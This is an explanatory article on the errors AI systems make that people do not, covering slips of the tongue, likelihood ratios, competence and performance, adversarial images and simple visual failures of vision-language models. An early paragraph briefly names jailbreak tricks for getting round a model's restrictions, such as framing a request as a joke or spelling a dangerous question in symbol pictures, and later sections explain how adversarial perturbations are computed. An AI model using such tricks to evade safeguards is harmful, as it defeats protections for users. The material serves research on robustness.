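# Nonhuman errors as evidence about how AI systems think

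## What an error can show about a mind

Nonhuman errors are mistakes that artificial intelligence (AI) systems make but people rarely or never make on the same task. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers study them partly because users need to know when a system is likely to fail, and partly because the errors can be evidence of how the system reaches its answers. AI systems also make many of the same mistakes as people, and much of the research involves working out which errors are shared and which are nonhuman.

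Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argued that strangeness sets machine mistakes apart from human ones, rather than frequency or severity. On their account, human mistakes tend to come at the edge of what a person knows. They cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. They also become more common with fatigue, and people who make them often admit they don't know. Schneier and Sanders think the language models behind chatbots don't follow this pattern. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and its false statements sound as confident as its true ones.

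Schneier and Sanders gave examples rather than measurements, and they wrote in January 2025, a long time ago in this field. They also conceded that some of the behavior resembles that of people. Small changes in wording can swing a model's answer, as pollsters find with people. A model that guesses "America" when asked about an obscure place may be relying on what psychologists call the availability heuristic, as people do when they give the first answer that comes to mind. Some tricks for getting round a model's restrictions, such as passing a request off as a joke, resemble ordinary confidence tricks. Others, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of typed symbols, would fool no human. The claim therefore has three parts, each of which could be true or false independently: that people do not make errors of this kind, that the errors scatter across topics, and that models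 show no sign of doubt when making them. Testing any of these requires comparing models with people on the same task.

### Terms

*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes a neural network as a very large collection of simple units joined by connections of variable strength, called weights. The network's architecture is its fixed design, which consists of its parts, their connections and the operations they can perform. Training adjusts the weights to improve some quantity, called the training objective. The training diet is the data the network learns from, including their content, amount, order and quality.

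An odd error can originate in a system's architecture, training objective, training data or interface, and researchers who agree that an error is real often disagree about which of these produced it. A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are often pieces of words, and the model's objective in the main phase of training is to give a high probability to the token that comes next. A vision-language model also takes images, through a component called an image encoder. A reasoning model is a language model with extra training in writing out intermediate steps before it answers. The interface is the form in which a system receives a task and must answer it, including the tokens, the patches into which software divides an image, and the answer format.

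### What failures reveal that successes hide

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1996) gave a general reason for looking at failures. He distinguished an artifact's inner environment, its substance and organization, from the outer environment in which it operates. When the two fit well, behavior depends mostly on the task. A weight-driven clock and a battery-driven clock show the same time, so someone who sees only the hands cannot tell them apart. An economist can often predict how a profit-maximizing firm will change its prices after a new sales tax while knowing almost nothing about how it makes decisions.

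No real system adapts perfectly, however, and at the limits the inner properties "show through", in Simon's phrase. His example is an electric motor that has to reverse direction. On an easy schedule, an observer learns only what the task required. If the task requires faster reversals than the motor's electrical and mechanical properties allow, the lag reveals something about those properties. Similarly, a bridge is just a level surface for traffic until an overload exposes the strength of its materials.

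Simon added that a taxing environment mainly reveals what limited performance. Overloading a bridge shows how strong its girders are, and a single error is likewise evidence about one part of a system rather than the whole. Language models complicate this because they are trained for one objective and usually tested on a different task. An answer that is wrong for the tester's task can still be a good prediction of text, and such an error is better evidence about the environment that shaped the model than about its internal limits.

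Linguists have long used human errors in this way. Fromkin (1971), in *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances*, drew on more than six hundred slips of the tongue that she, her colleagues and her friends had collected. The sounds of fluent speech run together, so correct speech alone doesn't show whether speakers assemble words from separate sounds. In some slips, two consonants change places while the rest of each word stays intact. "Keep a tape" becomes "teep a cape", and "the zipper is narrow" becomes "the nipper is zarrow". These exchanges are hard to explain unless speakers handle the consonants as units at some stage. Groups of consonants can also split, as in "frish gotto" for "fish grotto", where the "r" has moved by itself.

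Fromkin also used the absence of an error as evidence. The "ch" in "chilly" consists phonetically of a "t" followed by a "sh". If speakers assembled it from those two pieces, slips should sometimes split it, as they split the "gr" of "grotto". She found no such case in her own collection or in English examples published by others. When "pretty chilly" became "chitty pilly", for example, the whole "ch" moved. She concluded that English speakers produce "ch" as a single sound.

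She acknowledged that many slips go unheard or happen when nobody can write them down, and that a listener with a theory may hear what she hopes to hear. As a check, she compared her collection with about a hundred errors that other researchers had taken from tape recordings, and she found no sharp differences in the kinds of error. Stories about chatbots that recommend eating rocks are selected in a similar way, since few people share ordinary mistakes.

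### Errors as a likelihood ratio

Fromkin's reasoning can be put in terms of probability. Let S and S' be two hypotheses about the structure of a system. The weight of an error as evidence for S over S' is the likelihood ratio:

P(error given S) / P(error given S')

A ratio above 1 favors S, a ratio below 1 favors S', and a ratio of 1 favors neither. The odds on S after the observation are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio.

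Suppose a network does addition. Under S, it has stored a long list of sums from its training data, and under S', it has learned a general rule. The probabilities below are invented.

| Observation | Probability if it stores sums (S) | Probability if it has a rule (S') | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a sum absent from training | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 |
| Wrong answer to a sum with smudged digits | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
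| Right answer to a sum present in training | 0.99 | 0.98 | about 1 |
| Right answer to a sum absent from training | 0.10 | 0.95 | about 0.1 |

A tester who initially gives the stored-list hypothesis a 20% chance has odds of 1 to 4. One wrong answer to an unfamiliar sum raises the odds to 18 to 4, or a probability of about 82%. Even a hundred wrong answers to smudged sums would leave the probability at 20%, because both hypotheses predict those errors equally well. A correct answer can also be informative if the tester picks an item for which the hypotheses predict different results, as the last row of the table shows.

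In the formula, an error's weight as evidence depends on how much better one hypothesis predicts it than the other, not on how odd it looks. An absurd answer can't help us choose between two hypotheses that predict it equally well, but an ordinary mistake that only one of them predicts may come close to settling the matter. The ratios from several errors can be multiplied only if the errors are independent given the structure, so a thousand wrong answers with a single cause may count for little more than one.

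In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) describe an error that does little to separate machines from people. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenes, each with two completions to choose from. In one scene, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is what happens to the soup. It gets colder, since it is not on the stove. People and models both tended to get this wrong, although both did well when the soup was on the stove. People answered 71% of all questions correctly. The model Gemma 4 12B tended to prefer the right answer more strongly on the types of question that people answered more accurately, with a correlation of 0.89.

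On these data, a model's wrong answer to the soup question is almost no evidence that it matches patterns where a person would reason, because the likelihood ratio for that conclusion is close to 1. In a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again when they saw it later in the session, so inattention alone does not explain the human errors. Models varied in how closely their responses resembled those of people. DeepSeek-R1, at 90%, and GPT-5.2, at 87%, were more accurate than the human participants and responded less like them.

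Studdiford and Lupyan also altered the activity of units inside the models and traced the humanlike responses mainly to units sensitive to the specific content of a scene. They could not do the same to their human participants, so they could only infer from behavior that people rely on the same kind of mechanism.

The 71% also matters because it is easy to assume that people would score close to 100% on questions about soup and stoves. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for this kind of assumption. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies it to critics of neural networks, who scrutinize the machine's score but compare it with an inflated view of human ability that nobody has checked.

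### Competence and performance

The probabilities in a likelihood ratio depend on the test conditions. Suppose the adding network has a rule but needs to write down the digits it carries, and the tester gives it no room for them. Its chance of failing on an unfamiliar sum might rise from 0.05 to 0.60. If the stored list still fails with probability 0.90, the ratio drops from 18 to 1.5, and an error that seemed decisive is now only weak evidence for the stored list.

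Cognitive scientists handle this problem by distinguishing competence from performance, as the linguist Noam Chomsky did in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the relevant knowledge.

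Research on infants and animals shows how to tell whether an error comes from a missing ability or from an obstacle to using it. Babies who drop their toys may not know that unsupported objects fall, or they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed infants a puppet show in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated, the infants looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised that they didn't fall. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, and the shape of their vocal tract might be the reason, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with sign language instead. He learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Signing does not depend on the vocal tract, so his failure makes it safer to conclude that the ability was missing.

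Firestone proposes three ways of making comparisons between people and machines equally fair:

- Give the machine human limits, for instance by slowing a game-playing program down to human reaction times.
- Give people the machine's limits, for instance by making them choose from the same fixed list of labels.
- Fit the task to each party, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and adults with money.

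One reported difference between people and neural networks disappeared when researchers adapted the test to the networks. Earlier researchers had found that people can recognize an object from a small piece of a photograph, but that their accuracy drops sharply once the piece is below a certain size. The networks' accuracy declined gradually, so the researchers inferred that people recognize objects in a fundamentally different way. But they had selected the pieces through experiments on people. When another team selected pieces based on the networks' responses, the networks' accuracy dropped sharply too. People and networks still needed different pieces, so a difference remained, though a smaller one than originally claimed.

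Another difference remained between people and image-classifying networks. Nine networks learned to judge whether one shape encloses another, but performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. People and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and giving the networks human limits could hardly have closed the gap, since people were already doing better. Firestone took this as a sign of a deep difference. The networks all dated from before 2020, so newer designs need to be tested separately.

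Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the same distinction to language models. They define competence without reference to knowledge, as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. In their view, researchers are quick to suspect that a model has passed a test without the relevant competence and slow to suspect that it has failed one despite having it. They call the assumption that a failure always indicates missing competence "auxiliary oversight", because it overlooks auxiliary factors, meaning causes of failure that are not part of the ability under test. They describe several:

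- **Demands of the task.** Researchers can ask a model in words whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or they can compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two strings. Comparing probabilities often shows better grammar. Unequal preparation can distort a result as well. In one study people outperformed models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions and practice and the models had not. With a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.
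- **Too little computation.** One experimental model refines its internal state over repeated passes before answering. It had to complete a sentence about putting glow sticks into jars, in which someone needs larger jars because something is too big. After a few passes it favored "jars", and after more passes it favored "glow sticks", which is correct.
- **Interference inside the network.** Some small networks trained on clock arithmetic form a general method and still do badly on new problems, because memorized answers get in the way until later training clears them out. Such a network contains both a rule and a stored list, so the two hypotheses in the invented example above need not exclude each other.

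The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, "mechanistic chauvinism", is dismissing a competence because its mechanism is not human. A network that adds by a method no person uses is still competent at addition if the method works for new numbers, whereas a table of memorized sums is not. On this view, a nonhuman error may reveal a nonhuman method, but showing that the method is a poor one takes further evidence.

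This kind of explanation is risky because a determined defender can find an auxiliary factor behind any failure. For example, one research group reported that language models match or surpass the average person at completing analogies between strings of letters. Another group shuffled the order of the alphabet, saw performance fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The first group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. This leaves open whether counting is part of the ability or an obstacle to showing it.

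Millière and Rathkopf think this depends on whether the failure arises in the parts of the system that explain its successes, and they consider looking inside the model the most direct way to find out. Anyone who claims hidden competence without looking inside should at least predict that performance will recover once the obstacle is removed. That prediction held for the infants but not for Nim.

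### Error consistency

Two observers can both score 80% on a test and fail on entirely different questions. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compares patterns of error by adapting Cohen's kappa, a statistic social scientists use to measure agreement between raters. The resulting measure, error consistency, is the degree to which two observers fail on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone predict. Wichmann and Geirhos regard predicting human errors image by image as a much stricter requirement on a model than matching overall human accuracy.

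The calculation begins with the agreement that chance would produce. If the observers have accuracies p1 and p2 and their errors are independent, they will both be right on a share p1p2 of the items and both wrong on a share (1 − p1)(1 − p2). So:

expected agreement = p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two observers each get 80 out of 100 items right. By chance, they would both be right on 64 items and both wrong on 4, which gives an expected agreement of 0.68. If they actually agree on 84 items, 72 that both get right and 12 that both get wrong, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. If they shared all 20 errors, kappa would be 1, and if they shared none, it would be −0.25.

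Both observers must respond to the same items, which should be hard enough that someone fails but not so hard that everybody guesses. The measure records only whether each answer was right, so two observers count as agreeing even if one mistakes a cat for a dog and the other mistakes it for a truck.

Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use a similar strategy. For example, two sorting programs can follow different procedures and return identical lists. Geirhos and colleagues interpret a kappa of zero as a sign of different strategies, and they found values little above chance when comparing people with image-classifying networks. That interpretation assumes the errors are systematic. Two tired people who use the same strategy but lapse at random moments would also have a kappa near zero.

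A large gap in accuracy also limits kappa. If one observer is right on 95% of items and the other on 60%, kappa cannot exceed about 0.15, even if the weaker observer misses every item the stronger one misses. A low kappa between people and a machine that greatly outperforms them may therefore reflect the difference in accuracy rather than a difference in which items are hard for each.

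## Adversarial images

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a neural network mislabel it. Researchers call the alteration a perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and described a way to make them.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) describes a way to make a network mislabel a photograph it had classified correctly. The researchers chose a wrong label, then used a computer search to look for the smallest change r to the photograph x that would make the network give x + r that label. An exact solution is hard to find, so they settled for an approximate one. The method worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied. AlexNet, which won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, labeled a series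 of altered photographs "ostrich", although people can hardly tell them from the originals.

Random noise does much less damage than adversarial perturbations. In one comparison, Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial perturbations about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The network's errors therefore depend much more on the direction of the change than on its size.

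Adversarial images also transfer, meaning that an image made to defeat one network often defeats another. When digits were altered to defeat a network with 200 units in each hidden layer, a network with 100 units per layer misclassified 20.3% of them. Random noise more than four times as large caused errors on only 5%. Some transfer occurred even between networks trained on separate halves of the data. This would be very unlikely if each perturbation depended on chance details of one network's weights, so the networks must have something in common.

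### Many tiny changes

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial images because they behave too much like linear functions. Earlier explanations had attributed the vulnerability to the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

A linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, which gives w·x for inputs x and weights w. Adding a perturbation η changes the output by w·η. Suppose that no input may change by more than ε. An attacker does the most damage by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative, because every input then pushes the output the same way. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the total is:

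shift in output = ε × m × n

A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 inputs. Suppose a linear unit has a mean absolute weight of 0.01, and each input changes by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, in the direction that raises the output. Each change raises the output by only about 0.00004 on average, but together they raise it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. If the standard logistic function converts the output to a probability, a shift from −2.95 to +2.95 raises the probability from 5% to 95%.

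Random noise is much weaker because most of the contributions cancel when each input goes up or down at random. If every weight is 0.01 in size, the same arithmetic gives a typical shift of about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than the attacker's.

Engineers build deep networks largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected an attack that works on linear models to work on deep networks too. They calculated how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's error, then moved every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increased it. One such step changed a network's label for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon". On handwritten digits, with a larger step that left the digits readable, one type of deep network mislabeled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A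 simple classifier with no hidden layers mislabeled 99.9%.

Since the simple classifier fails as well, the error is poor evidence of a flaw peculiar to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network, unlike a shallow linear one, can represent a function that resists these attacks. Ordinary training doesn't require it to learn one. When they included adversarial images in training, a method now called adversarial training, the deep network's error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%. The improved network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

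### Features that people do not use

The linear argument explains how a small change can have a large effect, but it explains less about what the change consists of. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a perturbation contains real information about the attacker's target class, even though it looks like meaningless static when magnified.

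They defined a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image, such as a measure of how furry the object looks. For a task with two classes, whose labels y are +1 and −1:

- A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to agree with the correct label.
- A useful feature is robust if that average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each image.
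- A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust.

Training for accuracy rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust. Accuracy alone does not favor ears and tails over a faint pattern of pixels that predicts the label equally well.

The main experiment tested whether such faint patterns exist in ordinary photographs:

1. Train a network in the usual way on labeled photographs.
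2. Take one of the photographs, say of a dog, and pick a target class at random, say "cat".
3. Alter the photograph slightly so that the network classifies it as a cat. A person still sees a dog.
4. Put the altered photograph in a new training set with the label "cat", and do the same with the rest of the photographs.
5. Train a second network from scratch on the new set alone.
6. Test the second network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their normal labels.

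To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled, yet the second network trained on it classified normal photographs well. It could not have learned to do this from the visible shapes, because the target labels were random and a dog's shape did not predict whether the label would be "cat". Only the perturbations predicted the labels. What the network learned from them also worked on unaltered photographs, so those photographs must contain the same patterns.

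Ilyas and colleagues also ran a harsher version in which the target label followed a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was labeled a cat. A network that relied on shape would learn to call dogs cats, but the networks trained on this set also did well on normal photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training photographs so that they contained mainly the features that an adversarially trained network relied on. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that resisted attack fairly well. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the training data, and an error that looks like a defect in the network may instead come from its data and training objective. This would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn similar non-robust features.

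Non-robust features don't account for every adversarial image. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial images from which a second network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such images "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the larger claim that adversarial images reflect real features at all. A single adversarial image is therefore ambiguous evidence, because either a shared pattern in the data or a fault in one network could have produced it. Testing whether the image also fools other networks helps to distinguish the two.

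### Artifacts and invisible patterns

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked what kind of thing a non-robust feature is. People may fail to recognize these features because their eyesight isn't sharp enough, or because the patterns are spread across the whole image in a way their minds can't take in. Buckner also asked whether people would use these features to classify objects if they could recognize them.

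He proposes that some of the features are artifacts, which predict the label but come from the way the images were made or processed, while others are real patterns in the objects but invisible to people. Lens flare, for example, is an artifact that might help to predict that a photograph shows a beach, though it comes from the camera. The ultraviolet markings on some flowers are a real pattern that bees can use but people can't see.

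If a network relies on an artifact of the cameras or the processing, it has a weakness, and its accuracy should fall when those change. If it relies instead on a real pattern that people can't see, it may have learned something about the objects that people don't know, and the attack works by forging that pattern. The experiment with the mislabeled photographs can't separate these cases because its training and test photographs came from the same collection, and an artifact of that collection would have helped on both.

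*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) makes a similar distinction between two kinds of non-robust features. Some respond to dataset artifacts unrelated to the visible object. Others respond to small patterns that look meaningless in isolation but occur together with the object's robust features. Perturbations that involve the second kind may be less alien than they look.

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, found visible structure in adversarial perturbations. They reasoned that each network's perturbation contains part of a meaningful shape hidden by noise, and that averaging over many networks would cancel the noise and fill in the shape. For each of 200 photographs, they averaged 2,700 perturbations from 270 networks. The result was often a recognizable negative of the object in the photograph,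 such as the outline of a shark. Adding this negative to the photograph weakens the object's features. People who saw only the averaged perturbation picked the correct class from 20 options 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing.

These shapes also caused much of the drop in accuracy. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the original photographs correctly. Adding the part of the perturbation inside the object's outline lowered their accuracy to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack. Adding only the background part left it above 60%. Menn and colleagues did not rule out other causes, and attackers do not normally use an average over 270 networks. But the result is evidence against the idea that perturbations contain nothing a person could recognize.

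### Tests on people

For several years, hardly anyone checked whether adversarial images affect people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) ran one of the first careful tests in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. An attacker can calculate the best perturbation for a network whose weights are known, but nobody can do this for a brain, so they relied on transfer from networks to people. They made perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, and gave each network an extra layer that blurred the edges of the image as the human eye does.

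Thirty-eight people saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns to cut short further processing. They chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The perturbations changed each pixel by at most 32 steps out of 255. That is enough to notice but, according to Elsayed and colleagues, not enough to change what an unhurried person thinks the picture shows.

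Any noise might make a briefly shown picture harder to recognize, so the control was the same perturbation turned upside down. This kept the amount and texture of the noise but broke its alignment with the picture. Among people who judged cats and dogs, 22 of 35 were less accurate with the real perturbation than with the flipped one. The same was true of 23 of the 32 who judged vegetables and 16 of the 24 who judged spiders and snakes, though the last result was weaker. Menn and colleagues put the overall drop in human accuracy at about 10%.

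In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, people might see an airplane perturbed toward "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the perturbation's target class more often than chance in all three groups of pictures. Loss of image quality can't explain this, because it would not favor one wrong answer over the other.

The experiment shows that these perturbations are more than noise to human vision, but the effect was modest and depended on a very short glimpse, so it doesn't show that people are as vulnerable as networks. To explain why people do better with more time, Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback connections in the brain, which the tested networks lacked, may correct the first impression. Alternatively, they suggested, people may have weaknesses of their own that perturbations designed for these networks don't exploit.

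Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, gave people more time, showing fourteen people in a brain scanner each picture for 300 milliseconds in the center of their vision. The perturbations made a network label every picture "gibbon", but they did not impair the human judgments. However, the task was easy because people only had to say whether two pictures in a row both showed living things or both showed objects. Someone who mistook one animal for another would still have answered correctly.

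Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a machine had labeled images. Most of their experiments used "fooling" images, which are abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as objects. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 of these images, each with the network's label and a label taken at random from another image. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and 98% of them did better than chance.

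A random alternative is easy to reject, because an orange blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with the network's second-ranked label, such as "pretzel" for the bagel, and 91% of people still tended to pick the top-ranked one. They also showed people all 48 labels at once and asked "What is this?", without mentioning a machine. Agreement with the network was above chance for 90% of people and 81% of images. A test with only eight images that look like television static gave a similar result.

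The result is harder to interpret for altered pictures of real things. Zhou and Firestone showed people handwritten digits that a network had misread and asked which other digit the machine had seen. Nearly nine in ten people guessed better than chance. But some of the alterations changed as many as 14% of the pixels, and people could not answer with the digit's true identity. They could therefore have guessed correctly by noticing that a 4 had a few marks of a 7, without mistaking it for a 7.

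The findings undermine one popular argument, that only an alien process could connect these patterns with these labels. But people who can work out the machine's mistake still don't make it themselves, and that difference is what made adversarial images famous. The available answers also matter, because a network has to pick one of its fixed labels for a patch of static, while a person outside the laboratory could call it static.

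### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos consider it exceedingly unlikely that people have adversarial images in the strict sense. Changing each pixel in a picture of bananas by at most 1% of the brightness range can make ResNet-50, a common network, label it a crocodile. They conjecture that no change this small would make a person assign any picture they recognize to a different class, a claim that an experiment could refute.

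To prove the researchers wrong, someone would have to show people an adversarial image in the center of their vision for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and get them to choose "crocodile" over "banana". The researchers doubt anyone will, because people rely heavily on shape to recognize objects, and tiny changes to pixels can't do much to an object's outline.

They exclude ordinary pictures that are hard to recognize, ambiguous drawings and visual illusions, all of which others have called adversarial for humans, because each depends on a particular picture. The attack on a network is troubling because it works on nearly any picture and can produce any wrong answer the attacker chooses.

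By this standard, Elsayed and colleagues did not refute the conjecture. Their perturbations were about twelve times larger than the limit, the exposures were shorter, and each choice was between related classes. People were only around 75% accurate even on clean pictures, so they were already close to making mistakes. Zhou and Firestone tested whether people could anticipate a network's answer, which Wichmann and Geirhos regard as very different from being susceptible to the same error.

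Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) come closer to refuting the conjecture. They found that small perturbations bias people's choices even without time pressure, so human sensitivity to them is not only a product of brief displays. But this bias is much weaker than the effect the conjecture rules out, since someone may pick one of two pictures as slightly more catlike while seeing clearly that neither shows a cat.

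The comparison between people and networks is also biased in favor of people. An attacker who knows a network's weights can calculate which way to change each pixel. Researchers have no such access to human vision, and a person's answers vary from one trial to the next, so people have been tested only with attacks designed for other systems. If adversarial images for people did exist, researchers might well not have found them yet. The lack of known examples is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, although the stability of object outlines gives the conjecture some independent support.

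### Robust networks and current models

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested people on images that a network built to resist attack had misclassified. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and the attack could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. Their best network, trained on adversarial images using a lot of compute, correctly classified 93.68% of clean test pictures and 73.71% of attacked ones. The previous record on attacked pictures was about 71%.

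The network got 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked pictures wrong. Three members of the research team labeled those pictures without a time limit and were right about 64% of the time on average, about 25% lower than on the same pictures before the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid because they no longer showed the labeled class clearly enough. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. One picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to the people.

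It can be unclear whether an adversarial perturbation fools the viewer or changes what the picture shows. If a perturbation puts a recognizable bird over a blurry deer, "bird" may be a reasonable answer, and a benchmark that counts it as an error understates how close the network is to human performance. Removing the invalid pictures raised the network's accuracy under attack to 79.49%.

The result refutes the broad claim that perturbations of this size never change what people see, but not the crocodile conjecture, whose limit is about a third as large. The attack also only had to produce some wrong label, not one chosen in advance, and the pictures were so small that changing a few pixels could alter an outline. There were only three judges, all from the team's own laboratory.

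The study suggests that adversarial training brings a network's errors closer to human ones. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) similarly found that, with larger photographs, attacks misled people more easily if the attacked network had first been made robust. How nonhuman a network's errors are therefore depends at least partly on what its training rewards.

Making networks robust has been slow and takes a great deal of computation. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, recount how attackers broke one leading defense within a year, and several others shortly after a major conference had accepted them. Adversarial training has lasted better, but Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance on CIFAR-10 with existing methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the specialized chips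 then in use. They also predicted that accuracy on the attacked pictures would level off near 90%, roughly where they placed human accuracy, because some of those pictures no longer match their original labels.

GPT-4, a vision-language model from OpenAI, correctly labeled 44% of the same 2,629 difficult pictures. Nobody had designed the perturbations to defeat GPT-4, so part of its difficulty must come from transfer, the invalid pictures, or the small size of the images. An attack aimed at GPT-4 could lower its score further. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so neither its score nor the CIFAR-10 record shows how well the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 would withstand attacks aimed at them. The best-documented progress is on tiny pictures with ten possible labels, where the strongest network of 2024 still failed on about a quarter of the attacked images.

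## Simple visual questions that vision-language models get wrong

Vision-language models also make mistakes on pictures that contain no adversarial perturbation. For example, they miscount the places where two lines cross, or say that a dog with five legs has four. The same models can explain a chart or describe a photograph, so it is hard to tell whether the errors come from the part that processes images, the part that processes language, or the connection between them.

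### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, so a picture has to be turned into something similar. In a common design, this takes four steps:

1. Software resizes the picture and cuts it into small square patches.
2. An image encoder turns each patch into a long list of numbers. Engineers have usually trained the encoder to match pictures with captions.
3. A smaller component, the projection layer, converts each list into the format that the language model uses for its own tokens.
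4. The language model processes the converted patches together with the words of the question, and generates an answer.

The conversion of images into tokens is coarse. In its more detailed setting, OpenAI's GPT-4o used 170 tokens for each tile of 512 by 512 pixels, so each token covered about 39 by 39 pixels on average.

Each of the first three steps can lose information from the picture. Resizing may close a thin gap between two shapes, and the encoder may drop details that captions rarely mention, such as the exact distance between two circles. The encoder in this design also doesn't receive the question, so it can't process the relevant part of the picture in more detail. Even if the information reaches the language model, the model may not use it.

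### Lines, circles and grids

In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four leading models of the time, on simple drawings. Their test, called BlindTest, requires almost no knowledge of the world.

| Task | Guessing | Average of four models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines (0, 1 or 2) | 33% | 57% | 75% |
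| Judge whether two circles touch or overlap | 50% | 87% | 94% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 6% | 79% | 88% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20% | 39% | 66% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20% | 31% | 78% |
| Count nested squares | 25% | 75% | 92% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 47% | 74% |
| Count the colored paths between two stations | 33% | 49% | 58% |

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expect humans to score 100%. That is probably close to right for questions about two circles or three squares, but less certain for questions about a tangle of colored paths.

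Most of the errors happened when shapes were close together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted 66% of the overlapping circles correctly, and all of them once the researchers moved the circles apart. The models therefore understood the question and could count that high. On the two-circle task, however, GPT-4o made some mistakes even when the gap was as wide as a circle's radius.

Familiarity also affected the models' answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on grids rose from 26% to 53% when each cell contained a word, as cells in real tables usually do. All four models were good at counting five overlapping circles, but most failed almost completely at six. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a larger group of circles, it answered "five" more than 99% of the time. The other models also favored five much more for circles than for pentagons. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues attribute this to the Olympic logo, which has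 five rings.

### An extra leg

If a model miscounts six rings because the Olympic logo is so familiar, it should make similar mistakes with other familiar things. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision Language Models are Biased* by changing one detail at a time. They added a leg to pictures of 91 animals, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and altered flags, chessboards and other patterns. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

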